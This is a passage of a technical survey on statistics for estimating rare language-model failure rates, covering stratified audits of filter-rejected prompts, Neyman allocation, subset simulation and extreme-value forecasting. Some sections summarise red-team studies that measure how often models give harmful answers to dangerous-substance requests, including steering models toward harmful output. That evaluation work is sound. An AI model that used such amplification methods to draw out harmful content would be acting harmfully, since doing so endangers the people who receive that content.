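An evaluator who doesn't have the direct counts can't calculate coverage. Reichherzer and colleagues report the extrapolated rate and use the reweighted rate as a cross-check. A hundredfold gap between them, as in the first row, is a clear warning. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. The two estimates differed by a factor of about 3 in the third row, where both were much too low, and by nearly 4 in the sixth, where reweighting was fairly accurate.

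Stronger amplification produces more failures but can make reweighted estimates less accurate. In a separate experiment on short expressions, the researchers raised α by 2 above the chosen setting, and all 35 reweighted estimates stayed within a factor of three. When they raised it by 3, the median error was a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At the lower setting, a single answer had supplied 99% of that estimate, and it didn't appear in the new batch.

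The results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. All 41 targets had at least five failures in the direct count, which leaves out the rarest cases. The researchers also added a rule after seeing a case in which extrapolation would have been 11 times too high for one version of the model and 71 times too high for the other. Under this rule, the method gives no estimate if more than half of the amplified answers fail. All the evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code. The method mainly reduces grading. On the short expressions, it needed about 14,000 graded answers, compared with 56,000 for importance sampling with a separately chosen proposal, but it generated nearly as many answers in total.

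### Bounded weights

The design with 9,000 and 1,000 tests is in effect one of Hesterberg's defensive mixtures, in which a share λ of random tests caps every weight at 1/λ. An evaluator would get the same split on average by drawing each test from the whole pool with probability 0.105 and otherwise from the passed prompts. The cap is then 9.5. A failure among the rejected prompts reaches this cap because it counts as 950 failures, compared with 100 in a random sample of the same size.

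The cap limits how far a surprising failure can raise the estimate. In the running example, one such failure raises it to 0.167%, while in the example of Arief and colleagues it would produce a "probability" above 70. But the cap does not make the failure any easier to find. Unless the filter happens to catch an unexpected failure mode, only the λn random tests can find it. To have a 95% chance of including at least one prompt from a group that makes up a share r of the reference distribution, the evaluator needs about 3/(λr) tests. For the 98 mode C failures in the rejected set, that is about 290,000 tests, compared with about 31,000 if all the tests were random.

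Physicists who use neural networks to sample from complicated distributions have the same problem. Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* that their networks give every outcome some probability in theory, but can make parts of the distribution so unlikely that no sample of reasonable size includes them. They define a proposal's effective support as the region where its probability is more than ε times the reference probability. If a share r of the reference distribution lies outside that region, the chance that N draws all miss this share is about 1 − εNr, when εNr is small. For the rejected mode C failures, ε is 0.105, N is 10,000 and r is 0.000098, so the chance of missing them all is about 90%.

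Bounded weights do make a guaranteed upper limit possible. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a defensive mixture to test control systems such as adaptive cruise control. They prove that, with confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

Z̄ + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7·ln(2/β)/(3λ(N − 1)),

where Z̄ is the weighted estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results. The last term doesn't depend on the results, so it allows for failures that the sample missed. In a run of the running example with no rejected failures, the three terms are 0.072%, 0.017% and 0.82%, and the 95% limit is about 0.91%.

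That limit is correct but nine times the true rate. If the evaluator had instead tested 10,000 random prompts and found the expected ten failures, the ordinary 95% upper limit would have been about 0.17%. The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the error of a random sample, so the method is better suited to simulations that an evaluator can run in very large numbers. In the cruise control test, Dietrich and colleagues found that their limit approached the true failure rate faster than the ordinary one did.

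Other designs change the exploratory share during sampling. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) adds a component that often draws extreme values, then gradually reduces its share as the rest of the proposal adapts to the failures found. This helps if the early draws reach every important region, but if they miss one, the later draws are even less likely to find it.

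### Why effective sample size cannot reveal an unseen region

*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) shows that effective sample size can be close to the actual sample size even when the sample misses most of the reference distribution. In one test, the reference distribution had eight separate clusters, and the proposal copied one exactly and ignored the rest. The effective sample size was 98% to 99.6% of the actual sample size, although the proposal missed 87% of the distribution. For neural networks that Xu trained in the ordinary way and that covered only two of the eight clusters, the effective sample size was 91% to 97%, although they missed 78% to 87% of the distribution.

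If the proposal matches the reference distribution within one region, every draw from that region gets the same weight, which gives a perfect score on any check of how even the weights are. The same happens when an evaluator tests only prompts that passed the filter.

With 9,000 and 1,000 tests, the effective sample size is about 1,100 in every run, whether or not a rejected failure turns up. Calculating it from the failures alone is misleading. A run with 130 passed failures and no rejected ones has 130 equal weights, so the effective number of failures is 130. If one rejected failure turns up, its much larger weight reduces that number to 3. The check therefore gives a better result in runs where the interval excludes the true rate than in runs where the interval contains it.

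*Gradients should stay on Path* (2022), another study of neural-network samplers, describes a version of the check that does react to missed regions, because it calculates the weights on draws from the reference distribution instead of the proposal. This is easy to do for prompts, because the evaluator can draw random prompts from the pool and see what chance the design gave each of them. But the result describes coverage of prompts, and checking coverage of failures would require a random sample of failures. Evaluators use a filter because such a sample is hard to get.

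Evaluators can also check the average weight, which should be 1. Xu proves that it falls short by exactly the share of the reference distribution that the proposal can't reach. Testing only passed prompts gives an average of 0.05, so 95% of the pool had no chance of selection. The design with 9,000 and 1,000 tests gives exactly 1, so it passes this check even in the three runs out of four that find no failure among the rejected prompts.

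An evaluator might also keep testing until no new kinds of failure appear. Xu tried a similar rule, comparing the clusters that a full search found with those found in a quarter of it. In one case both searches found the same four of eight clusters, so the search looked complete, but the estimate of the missing share was wrong by 29 percentage points. Both searches can miss a hard-to-reach cluster, however large it is.

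Xu also proves that no finite number of queries can rule out an unseen region in these problems, because another distribution could give practically the same answers at every point queried and have nearly all its probability elsewhere. An evaluator with a fixed pool can do better, because random tests of the rejected prompts put an upper bound on the total number of failures there, whatever form they take. In the running example, 1,000 such tests without a failure give a bound of about 2,850, so the rejected prompts could still include all 98 mode C failures.

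## Stratified designs that test a share of the rejected prompts

The split of 9,000 passed and 1,000 rejected prompts is a form of stratified sampling, in which the evaluator divides the pool into groups, called strata, decides how many tests each group gets, and picks prompts at random within each. That split did badly because it put nine tenths of the tests into the group where extra tests reduced the standard error least. Dividing the same 10,000 tests differently can cut the standard error by more than half.

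### The stratified estimator

Suppose stratum h contains N_h of the pool's N prompts, and the evaluator tests n_h of them and finds k_h failures. The estimated failure rate of the pool is

Σ (N_h/N) · (k_h/n_h),

which weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of the pool. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator with a sampling probability of n_h/N_h for every prompt in stratum h, so it is unbiased if every stratum gets at least one test. Its variance is

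Σ (N_h/N)² · (S_h²/n_h) · (1 − n_h/N_h),

where S_h is the standard deviation of the results in stratum h. If a share p_h of its prompts fail, S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)). The last factor falls to zero when the evaluator tests a whole stratum. It makes little difference with 10,000 tests, so the figures below leave it out.

The weighting can change a reported rate a great deal. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) describes a check of machine translations from Pali that used a cheap risk score to choose which passages to oversample. A panel of language models found major errors in 207 of 3,000 sampled passages, or 6.9%. After weighting each stratum by its size, the estimate for the whole corpus was 2.9%, with an interval of 2.3% to 3.5%. The 500 passages with the highest scores contained about 140 of the 207 errors, but only about a tenth of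 the estimated 1,363 in the corpus.

### Neyman allocation

The best division of a fixed number of tests has been known since 1934, when the statistician Jerzy Neyman published it. The evaluator wants to minimise Σ N_h²S_h²/n_h while the n_h add up to n. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ N_h·S_h)² ≤ (Σ N_h²S_h²/n_h) · (Σ n_h).

The last factor is n, so the sum can't fall below (Σ N_h·S_h)²/n. It reaches that minimum when each group's number of tests, n_h, is proportional to N_h·S_h, the group's size times its standard deviation. When failures are rare, S_h is close to √p_h, and this gives the same division as the square-root rule.

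Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, look at the problem one test at a time. An extra test in stratum h lowers the sum by N_h²S_h²/[n_h(n_h + 1)]. In the design with 9,000 and 1,000 tests, testing one more rejected prompt would lower the sum about 600 times as much as testing one more passed prompt. Moving tests from the passed set to the rejected set keeps lowering the sum until the two gains are equal.

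In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.119 among passed prompts and 0.0171 among rejected ones. Multiplying each by its group's size gives about 5,965 and 16,249, so the rejected set should get 73% of the tests. Rejected prompts are much less likely to fail, but there are 19 times as many of them.

| Design | Passed prompts tested | Rejected prompts tested | Failures found | Standard error, as a share of the true rate | Chance of finding no rejected failure |
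|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 500 | 9,500 | 10 | 32% | 6% |
| Mostly passed prompts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 130 | 52% | 75% |
| Equal split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 74 | 24% | 23% |
| Neyman allocation | 2,685 | 7,315 | 41 | 22% | 12% |

Applying the Neyman split for X to both models also reduces how often Y wrongly looks safer than X, from about 1 in 4 comparisons to about 1 in 40.

The equal split does almost as well as the best one here. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), which is about choosing data to train a forecaster, shows that with two groups, an equal split is optimal exactly when N_h·S_h is the same in both, and a split in proportion to size is optimal exactly when S_h is the same in both. The second condition is far from true in the running example, where the standard deviation is seven times as large for passed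 prompts as for rejected ones.

If the cost per test differs between strata, Morikawa and colleagues note that each stratum's share should instead be proportional to N_h·S_h/√c_h, where c_h is the cost per test. If conversations in one stratum need an expert who costs four times as much as the usual judge, that stratum should get half as many tests, relative to the others, as it would at equal cost.

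### How the miss rate limits the saving

Stratifying by a filter saves few tests if the filter misses many failures. Let s again be the share of prompts that pass and m the miss rate. When failures are rare, Neyman allocation multiplies the variance of a simple random sample by about

(√(s(1 − m)) + √((1 − s)m))².

The first term comes from the passed prompts and the second from the rejected ones. With a perfect filter, m is zero and the result is s, so one that passes 5% of prompts reduces the tests needed by a factor of 20. The second term grows quickly as m rises above zero, because counting a few failures scattered through a very large group takes many tests.

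The table keeps the pool, the 1,000 failures and the 10,000 tests of the running example and changes only the miss rate.

| Miss rate | Share of tests for rejected prompts | Standard error | Random tests needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 7% | 204,000 |
| 1% | 31% | 10% | 99,000 |
| 10% | 59% | 16% | 37,000 |
| 27.8% (model X) | 73% | 22% | 20,000 |
| 86.3% (as for model Y) | 92% | 31% | 10,200 |

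Even if a filter caught 99% of the failures in every mode, almost a third of the tests would still have to go to prompts it had rejected. When the miss rate is as high as model Y's, the filter is nearly useless for estimating the failure rate, even though the prompts it passes fail about three times as often as those it rejects.

Making the filter stricter doesn't remove this limit. If fewer prompts pass but the miss rate m stays the same, the factor falls towards m but never below it. A filter that misses 27.8% of failures can therefore reduce the number of tests by a factor of at most 3.6. In practice, a stricter cut-off would also raise the miss rate.

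### What a clean audit of the rejected set proves

Often an evaluator has tested every prompt that passed the filter and wants to know whether the rejected ones can be ignored. Finding no failures in an audit of 1,000 rejected prompts isn't enough to show that they can. By the 3/ε rule, also known as the rule of three, the rejected prompts could still contain up to about 2,850 failures. The passed prompts contained 722, so the filter could be missing up to 80% of all failures.

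Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, work out how large such audits must be. Their main examples are searches for relevant documents, where a filter decides what people will read. For confidence 1 − δ that a group's failure rate is at most ε, the number of tests without a failure has to be at least

ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

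This is the exact form of the rule of three. At 95% confidence, a limit of 1% requires 299 tests and a limit of 0.5% requires 598. An evaluator who audits ten filters and wants 95% confidence in all ten 1% limits together needs 528 tests per filter instead of 299.

A limit of 1% may sound strict, but in a pool where one prompt in 1,000 fails it is very loose. For the running example, the audit sizes are:

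| Claim about the rejected set | Most failures it may contain | Tests needed, all without a failure | Chance that the audit finds no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of prompts fail | 9,500 | 299 | 92% |
| It has no more failures than the passed set | 722 | 3,940 | 32% |
| The filter misses at most 25% of failures | 241 | 11,800 | 3% |
| The filter misses at most 10% of failures | 80 | 35,500 | almost none |

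The last two claims are false for this filter, so the audit should fail. The second claim is true, since the rejected set contains only 278 failures, but an audit of 3,940 prompts would find at least one of them about two-thirds of the time. An evaluator who wants a good chance of proving a true claim therefore needs an audit that allows for a few failures. An audit of about 10,200 prompts can support the same claim with up to three failures, and would succeed about 65% of the time.

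Finding even one failure in the sample can considerably raise the upper limit on failures among the rejected prompts. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter excludes 70,000 of 100,000 sentences and an analyst checks 300 of the excluded sentences. At 97.5% confidence, the excluded set contains at most 853 relevant sentences if the check finds none, 1,287 if it finds one and 1,668 if it finds two.

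They also prove that no amount of testing on passed prompts can replace an audit of the rejected ones, because every rejected prompt could still fail.

Nor can a cleverer search of the rejected set make the audit much cheaper. Suppose a method limits failures in a rejected set of N₀ prompts to fewer than m′. It may wrongly do so with probability at most δ, and when the set contains no failures it has to succeed with probability at least 1 − β. The theorem says that, when there are no failures to find, it must test at least

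(1 − β − δ) · N₀/m′

rejected prompts on average, even if it chooses each prompt in the light of earlier results. The proof hides m′ failures at random among the rejected prompts. If the audit happens to test none of them, it looks exactly like an audit of a set without failures. With both error chances at 5%, limiting the rejected set to 722 failures takes at least about 1,180 tests, so a random audit of 3,940 is within a factor of about 3.3 of the best possible. The theorem covers guarantees that hold wherever the failures are. An evaluator who trusts the filter's scores within the rejected set could manage with fewer tests, but would then be relying on the very scores that the audit is supposed to check.

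The guarantee has two main conditions. First, the evaluator must fix the filter and the audit plan before seeing the results. If they retrain the filter to catch a failure they found, they need a new random sample to calculate a new limit. If they keep adding tests until the limit looks acceptable, they no longer have 95% confidence in it. Second, the judge must make no mistakes. This is a demanding assumption when nearly every rejected prompt is safe, because a few false alarms could outnumber the real failures.

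Some projects build this kind of audit into their data. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026) uses a scored word list to look for expressions of grievance, and has people label three samples. One is drawn at random from all sentences, one from sentences scoring at least 0.30, and one from sentences scoring at most 0.05. The low-scoring sample measures what the word list misses. Sentences scoring between 0.05 and 0.30 can appear only in the random sample, so the other two can't be combined into an estimate for the whole population.

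### Planning without knowing the failure rates

Neyman's formula requires each group's standard deviation, which depends on the failure rate that the evaluator is trying to measure. A small pilot in each group can provide estimates, but they can be badly wrong when failures are rare. A pilot of 500 rejected prompts contains no failures 86% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula allocates no further tests to the rejected set.

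Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, describes this problem in experiments with a treatment group and a control group. A group whose pilot results are all the same gets nobody in the main experiment. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that if the pilot stays small, the split calculated from it can still give less precise estimates than an equal split, however large the main experiment becomes. The danger is greatest when the two groups vary about equally or when extreme results are rare and large, such as a failure that occurs once in 3,400 prompts.

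Morikawa and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in model evaluation. In one test, they divided online comments into five equal groups by a classifier's confidence. The classifier's error rate ranged from 31.2% in the least confident group to 2.1% in the most confident. They then reported the mean squared error of several designs relative to that of an ideal design, which used the true standard deviations.

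| Number of labels | Equal split | Small pilot, then Neyman's formula | TS-Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.32 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 1.08 | 3.29 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 15.73 | 1.08 |

The pilot design gets worse relative to the ideal as the budget grows, because it keeps adding labels in the wrong groups. In an artificial test with error rates from 2% to 35%, its mean squared error reached 38 times the ideal.

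TS-Neyman, the researchers' own method, chooses one test at a time. Before each test, it draws a plausible standard deviation for every group from a distribution that is wider when the group has had few tests. It then tests the group with the largest expected gain. It will sometimes draw a high value for a group with no failures so far and test that group again. This worked well, but the rarest errors in either experiment were about 70 times as common as failures in the rejected set of the running example.

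Yamin proposes choosing the split that minimizes the worst-case loss over all the standard deviations that the pilot hasn't ruled out. For two groups, this split comes from putting the midpoint of each standard deviation's confidence interval into Neyman's formula. Suppose a pilot of 500 prompts from each group finds seven failures among the passed prompts and none among the rejected ones. The 95% intervals for the standard deviations are about 0.075 to 0.167 for the passed prompts and 0 to 0.085 for the rejected ones. Using the midpoints, the evaluator would give 87% of the remaining 9,000 tests to the rejected set, while the simple formula would have given it none. In total, the evaluator would test about 8,300 rejected and 1,700 passed prompts. The standard error would be 23%, close to the best possible 22%.

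Yamin also suggests a pilot of about n^(2/3) tests out of n. For 10,000 tests that is about 460, or 230 per group, and the 230 rejected prompts would include no failures 93% of the time. A pilot this small can measure the passed group's failure rate but provides hardly any information about the rejected group's, so the cautious rule matters more than the pilot. Dobi and colleagues advise much larger pilots. For a new policy, they recommend a few days of samples at the full daily size, both with and without the filter's scores.

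An evaluator who doesn't want to run a pilot can split the tests equally between passed and rejected prompts. Yamin shows that with two groups, an equal split never has more than twice the variance of the best split. Morikawa and colleagues recommend setting a minimum number of tests per group, because a design that is best for estimating the overall average may neglect small groups that matter for safety. Evaluators can use the audit table to choose this minimum. For example, an evaluator who wants to be able to put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in any group needs at least 299 tests in each.

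### Strata built from topics

Neyman allocation with two strata still provides little information about mode C. The 98 mode C failures that the filter rejects are spread through 950,000 prompts, and a random sample of 7,315 of those prompts has a 47% chance of including none of them. The failures may be much more common in one part of the set, such as one topic or language, and an evaluator can exploit this without knowing in advance which part.

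The evaluator can group the rejected prompts by subject. A program converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts prompts with similar embeddings into the same cluster. Suppose this produces 50 clusters, and all 98 mode C failures are in a cluster of 1,000 prompts about a user's delusions. Nearly 10% of the prompts in that cluster produce a mode C failure, compared with about 0.01% of all rejected prompts. The evaluator runs at least 100 tests in each cluster and divides the other 2,315 among the clusters in proportion to their size.

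The small cluster now gets about 102 tests instead of about eight, and they find ten failures on average. The standard error for mode C's rate falls from 113% of its true value to about 29%. If the other clusters are similar in size to one another, the standard error for the overall rate falls only from 22% to about 19%, so the main benefit is revealing a failure mode that the evaluator would probably have missed otherwise.

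The benefit shrinks quickly if the clusters match the failures less closely. If the mode C failures are in a cluster of 10,000 prompts, there is still a 30% chance of finding none of them, and if they are spread evenly over all 50 clusters, clustering doesn't help. Strata should therefore follow features that could plausibly separate failure modes and that the filter may have handled badly, such as language, conversation length or the date a topic first appeared. Dividing the rejected set more finely by the filter's score would barely help find mode C failures, because the filter scores them as low as harmless prompts.

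*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) makes a related case for splitting by domain. It combines many automatic ratings with a few human ones, which it uses to correct the automatic ratings. An automatic rater may be good at checking an answer about the capital of France but poor at judging advice on cooking a hamburger. The method corrects each domain separately, so it can rely on the automatic ratings more in domains where they are accurate. A filter's errors probably vary by subject too.

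### Importance sampling within strata

An evaluator can also guarantee each topic a number of tests and use the filter's scores to give more of them to the likelier failures within that topic. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, study this combination for classifiers already in use. They give each stratum tests in proportion to its size, draw items within it with probability proportional to a power of a score, and weight the results. Their guarantees assume positivity, independent draws, and finite variance of the weighted results.

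They tried the method on six datasets, with classifiers that were wrong between 0.44% and 18.9% of the time. The table gives each design's efficiency relative to simple random sampling, where a value of 2 means half the mean squared error.

| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
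| Company data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The combination was usually the best of the three, and it helped most where the scores were poor. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it better. On a second set of handwritten digits, however, importance sampling alone did better with 80 labels, reaching 3.44 compared with 2.20 for the combination.

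The theory for combining stratification with importance sampling is weaker than the experiments. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro give a condition for the combination to beat importance sampling alone, but their proof assumes that the weighted results in each stratum average out to that stratum's error rate. This is true only if the importance sampling already gives every stratum its proportional share of the tests. They chose proportional allocation because estimating each stratum's variance would take many labels. But when the scores differ mainly between strata, proportional allocation can lose most of the benefit of using them. In the running example, with passed and rejected prompts as the two strata, it would give the passed prompts only 500 of the 10,000 tests. The standard error would be 31%, about the same as for a random sample, compared with 22% for importance sampling with the square-root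 rule. The method therefore seems better suited to strata based on topics than to strata based on the score.

The experiments don't show what happens when a score misses a whole kind of error. The scores came mostly from the monitored classifier's own confidence, so the equivalent of mode C would be a group of high-confidence errors. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro report the error of the overall estimate but give no separate results for high-confidence errors.

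### Approximate Neyman allocation with a smaller model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, replace the pilot with a smaller and cheaper language model, called a surrogate. The surrogate answers every question in the pool ten times. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Calculate how much the surrogate's ten answers differ in meaning. Questions on which they all agree form one stratum, and the rest form four strata of equal size, from least to most disagreement.
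2. In each stratum, calculate p_h, the average share of answers that match the most common one. Give the stratum tests in proportion to N_h · (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75), with at least one test each.
3. Test the target model on random questions from each stratum and combine the results with the stratified estimator.

The estimate is unbiased whether or not the surrogate resembles the target model, because the surrogate affects only the number of tests in each stratum. Across four academic benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision, with an average reduction of 22.9%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels instead of 30 when GPT-5.4 Nano was the surrogate for GPT-5.4. With 70 labels, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to 28%.

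On one benchmark, the researchers compared the method with an ideal Neyman allocation, which used the target model's true results. The method's mean squared error was 83.7% of random sampling's, and the ideal allocation's was 82.8%. Five strata worked better than two (88.5%) or eight (85.5%), because too few strata mix easy and hard questions and too many leave only a handful of tests in each.

Liu and colleagues first tried importance sampling with a separate weight for each question, but it did no better than random sampling on any of the four benchmarks. They blame the very large weights on questions where the surrogate was confident but the target model was not, and they describe these mismatches as systematic rather than rare. Stratified sampling gives every question in a stratum the same weight, so the mismatches affect the estimate much less.

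The added 0.75 provides further protection because √(p_h(1 − p_h)) is at most 0.5, so no stratum can get more than 1.67 times as many tests per question as another, apart from rounding. This suits benchmarks where wrong answers are fairly common, but it would give up nearly all the savings when failures are rare. In the running example, even with the true failure rates in place of p_h, the formula would assign only about 560 of the 10,000 tests to passed prompts, and the standard error would be 30%.

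All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and the researchers say that extending the method to open-ended answers remains difficult. They didn't test the method on rare failures that the surrogate gives no sign of. In a safety test, such failures would fall into the stratum where the surrogate's answers all agree. The formula would still assign tests to that stratum, but the prompts would be drawn at random, so finding a rare failure mode would take as many tests as in any other random audit.

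## Rare-event methods that work from the target model's own behaviour

Stratified sampling relies on guessing from the prompts alone where failures might be. Several newer methods run the target model first and use its responses to decide what to test next. Responses that come close to failure show where to look, so these methods don't need a filter, but they work only if some responses come close.

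### Subset simulation

An event with a probability of one in 1,000 is hard to sample directly. It is easier to reach in three steps that each have a probability of one in ten. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published this idea in 2001, as subset simulation, for engineering problems. It requires a measure of how severe each response is, not just whether it failed. With 1,000 prompts per level, the procedure is:

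1. Draw 1,000 prompts from the reference distribution, run the target model on each, and rank the responses by severity.
2. Keep the worst tenth. The mildest of these 100 responses sets the first threshold, which about 10% of all prompts reach.
3. Make small random changes to the 100 prompts until there are 1,000 again, and run the model on each variant. If a variant's response falls below the threshold, discard it and count the earlier prompt again.
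4. Treat the result as a sample of the prompts that reach the first threshold. Keep its worst tenth, set a second threshold, and repeat.
5. Stop when at least a tenth of the current 1,000 responses are failures.

After k completed thresholds, the estimated failure rate is 0.1^k · (n/1,000), where n is the number of failures in the last set. The first level takes 1,000 runs and each later one takes 900, because the 100 kept prompts already have responses.

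The changes in the third step must also preserve the proportions of the reference distribution, so the evaluator needs to calculate how probable one prompt is relative to another. Nobody has a formula for this for real conversations. Eshra and colleagues avoid the problem by building an artificial distribution. Their method, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small surrogate model. Slightly different numbers give a slightly different prompt.

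In one run, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, produces at least 20,000 tokens in response to such a prompt. Severity here is the length of the response.

| Level | New runs | Length threshold | Share of current prompts that reach it | Estimated share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 878 tokens | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 900 | 1,719 tokens | 10% | 1% |
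| 3 | 900 | 8,118 tokens | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 900 | 20,000 tokens | 33.5% | 0.0335% |

The estimated rate is therefore about one in 3,000, based on 3,700 runs. Running 3,700 random prompts instead would have produced only about 1.2 responses of that length on average, so the standard error would have been about 90% of the true rate. For subset simulation, the standard error would be about 17% if the prompts within each level were independent, but it is larger in practice because variants of the same prompt resemble one another.

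### RareTrap's results

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for overlong responses and for responses that repeat themselves almost completely. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for overlong responses. They used the same surrogate for every open-weight model, and the share of prompts that produced at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The share for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%, and in nearly all of these cases hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance before the model wrote any visible answer.

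Many of these events were not rare. In 16 of the 40 tests of open-weight models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts produced the behaviour, so the researchers stopped there. The lowest probability in the main results was about one in 4,300.

The probabilities apply only to these artificial prompts, and replacing the surrogate changes them greatly. Nemotron Nano 9B produced overlong responses to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.93% of prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary. Comparisons between models also depend on the surrogate. Qwen3.8-27B produced overlong responses 55 times as often as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning with one surrogate and 13 times as often with another. In the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, so that estimate describes the model and the filter together.

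The researchers checked RareTrap against random sampling in four cases, with five runs in each. In each case, the average of the five runs fell within random sampling's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these checks covered.

They also warn that ties in severity can bias the result. Suppose a judge grades harm from 1 to 5, and in the first sample 30% of responses get a 2 and none score higher. The first threshold is a grade of 2, which 30% of prompts reach, but the formula counts them as 10%, so the final estimate will be three times too low. Safety judges often use short scales like this, so an evaluator would need to multiply by the actual share at each level, which RareTrap doesn't yet do.

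### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Another approach is to test an ordinary sample of prompts and forecast how much worse the worst prompt in a larger sample will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each prompt's chance of failure, f(x). A prompt that produces only harmless answers in a small test may still have a one in 10,000 chance of failing, which a plain count of failures misses.

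Let Q(n) be the chance of failure that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple pattern for the riskiest prompts. With ψ = −log(−log Q(n)), the pattern is

log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where a and b are constants. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest chances of failure in the sample and extend it to larger n. In other words, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

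For example, suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts, and the tenth riskiest fails once in 10^6 tries while the riskiest fails once in 10^4. Going from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1% has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold step cuts it by another third, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for the riskiest of 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then fail about once in 60 tries.

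Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the chance that a Claude model would produce one particular sentence, because they could calculate this without generating thousands of answers. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts, based on 900, came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts came that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of several thousand on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

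The forecasts were better in a smaller but more realistic test, in which the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The researchers left out substances for which a prompt had succeeded at least half the time in the initial sample of 100, since a developer would not need a forecast for those.

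All the forecasts assume that tested and future prompts come from the same distribution, and a filter breaks this assumption. Suppose the evaluator draws 1,000 prompts from the 5% that pass the filter. If the filter never rejects a high-risk prompt, these 1,000 stand for 20,000 prompts in the pool, and the forecast will be too high unless the evaluator multiplies n by 20. If the filter does reject high-risk prompts, multiplying n cannot correct the forecast, because the ten highest chances come from failure modes that the filter recognises and prompts from any other mode have no effect on the line.

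Even a random sample can miss a failure mode. In the running example, mode C accounts for one prompt in 10,000, so a random sample of 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. From such a sample, the evaluator might forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts will fail once in 60 tries, although about ten of them would fail every time.

### Estimating how often one prompt leads to failure

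Measuring f(x) by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly relied on a single sentence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much checking a single answer can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, its answers were harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, the judge flagged at least one answer for 74% of the requests. But the judge's mistakes could explain much of this increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless.

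Their method uses importance sampling over answers to estimate f(x) with fewer samples. It samples from a modified version of the target model that gives harmful answers more often, similar to the amplified models of Reichherzer and colleagues. The estimate is the average weighted result, where each failure's weight is its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the modified one.

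The researchers create the modified model by adjusting the target model's internal activations, a technique called steering. They also blend the two models' probabilities for each token to keep the modified model closer to the original. This gives weaker protection than Hesterberg's defensive mixture, because the weights multiply from token to token. If half of each token's probability comes from the target model, a weight can at most double with each token, so it could reach about a million after 20 tokens. Switching back to the target model partway through an answer limits the problem, because the weight stops changing at that point.

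The estimates matched those from 10,000 random answers per request but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In the rarest cases, the researchers estimated probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 10,000 random answers contain only one failure on average, and none about 37% of the time, so the comparison is a weak check on accuracy for failures this rare.

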